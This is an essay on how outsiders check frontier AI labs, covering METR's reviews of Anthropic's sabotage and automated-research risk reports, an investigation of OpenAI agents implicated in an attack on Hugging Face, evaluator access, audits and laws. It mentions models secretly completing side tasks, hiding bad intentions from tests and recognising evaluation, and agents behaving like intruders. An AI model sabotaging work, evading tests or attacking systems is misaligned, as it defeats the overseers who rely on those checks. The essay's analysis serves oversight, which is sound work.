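METR has gone furthest in checking a lab's own risk reports. For its review of a 2025 pilot report by Anthropic, METR received an unredacted copy and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. Two more reviews followed in 2026. The table compares their terms with those of the Hugging Face investigation.

| | Anthropic: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic: automated research | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack |
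|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal supplement, survey questions, material from the earlier review | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent transcripts, talks with nine researchers |
| Payment | None | None | None, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Company's control over publication | Could redact or veto | Could redact or veto | Could redact non-public information |

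METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to independently take harmful actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had redacted five passages from the public version. METR read them and thought the redactions struck a fair balance, though it would have released some of the information in one passage. METR's review helps outsiders, who would otherwise have to guess whether the missing text undermined the argument.

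Private correspondence also gave METR information that the report had left out. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete a side task had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring. But the problems also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

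METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from the tests, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. It also said it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist before the release, so a review in time to stop the release would have had a weaker basis for the same conclusion.

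The second review found a more basic problem. Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so respondents who put the chance at 40% and at zero would have given the same answer.

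After five employees initially gave a higher answer, Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic was expected to correct this after METR objected. METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because it had other evidence, including its own tests.

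Readers of the original report could not have found the missing answer. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the material that exposed it and for letting METR publish an unflattering review. But Anthropic had the right to veto both reviews. METR describes the veto as part of a pilot process and wants future companies to have only the right to redact sensitive information. Until that happens, readers can't tell from the published reviews how a company would treat a review that found its model too dangerous.

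### What OpenAI let investigators see

The Hugging Face investigators had less control over their scope. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators could not examine the security questions or the causes in training. The first visit, which lasted two days, was meant to be the only one. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion.

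Wijk and colleagues pointed out the gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. They already had some of these transcripts. They then traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that sent them, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to test whether a company has handed over enough data, and it worked because OpenAI cooperated.

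Shortly before this investigation began, METR described what a thorough one would need. According to The Decoder, its list included complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators got transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the main model or search its training data. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model. The investigators could describe what the agents did much better than they could explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved that way.

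OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it still depends on the goodwill of companies, which give it access and free use of their models. Wijk and colleagues admitted they were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their main conclusions. Their candour is admirable, but investigators shouldn't have to worry about whether a company will invite them back.

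A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested a law to require that access after serious incidents. The criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI did more than it had to. But the case for a law is strong, because the next company to have a serious incident might not invite outside investigators.

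### Evaluators who stay

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the evaluators who were promised ongoing access by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 are working inside the labs, but they have less access than employees do.

Ongoing access could solve the timing problem, because an evaluator could examine a model before staff used it widely. An evaluator who attends ordinary meetings might also learn about problems that nobody thought to document. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing is a good example of what such access can reveal. But the terms of access still need to state clearly whether evaluators may publish without permission and whether the company can remove them for what they find.

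The labs' worries about secrecy are legitimate. METR (2026) disclosed that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a digital key that let them run publicly available models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. An evaluator with deep access to several labs would be a tempting target, since one successful break-in could expose confidential information from all of them.

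### Audits and legal powers

An audit can cover how a company works as well as what its models do. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), now run by Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier labs. The lowest is close to today's limited outside testing, and the highest is meant to be reliable enough to support an international treaty. The levels would at least stop a company from describing both a short visit and continuous inspection simply as "audited".

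The laws and agreements that could require such audits are at an early stage. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, by which time the labs will probably have replaced their current models several times. California has taken up the idea of a registry of AI auditors, which could help the public judge the auditors but would not by itself give them access to a lab. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for an external auditor, but it is voluntary, the Associated Press reported. A company could therefore refuse to answer its auditor's questions.

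The European Commission, unlike METR, can examine a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, ask for access to source code, and fine a company that refuses. But these powers apply to models on the European market, so a research model that a lab used only internally might fall outside them. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and the public might learn only the outcome.

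### Checking a single claim

A lab that says its weights are safe from criminal groups is roughly claiming to have reached SL3 on RAND's scale, the level that stops criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. The table shows what different people could establish about this claim, assuming that the auditor has full access and the insider is an engineer who works with the weights.

| Question | Rater | Auditor | Insider |
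|---|---|---|---|
| What has the lab promised? | Can read the public policy | Can compare it with internal rules | Knows which rules staff follow |
| Where are the copies? | Can't tell | Can search the systems the lab reveals | May know of a forgotten copy |
| Who can reach them? | Can't tell | Can check permissions and try to get round them | Knows their own access and some colleagues' |
| Would the defences stop a gang? | Can only judge the description | Can hire a team to attack them | Can point out weaknesses, but may never have tested them |
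| Has anyone stolen them? | Only if the theft becomes public | Can examine records, which may miss a skilled thief | May have heard of an incident |

The rater can still catch a claim that contradicts the lab's own documents. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders from its scope, so a rater could object if the company claimed to be safe from a gang that had recruited one of its skilled engineers.

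Auditors can verify more than other outside observers, but only for the systems and dates they examine. A lab might pass an audit in March and give a new contractor access in April. Even when a mock attack fails, it shows only that one team didn't get in with the time and money it had.

An insider may notice an exception that everyone else has missed, but has little reason to risk their job by reporting it. William Saunders had left OpenAI months before he told the Senate how easily engineers could have stolen GPT-4, and nobody outside the company could check whether the weakness still existed.
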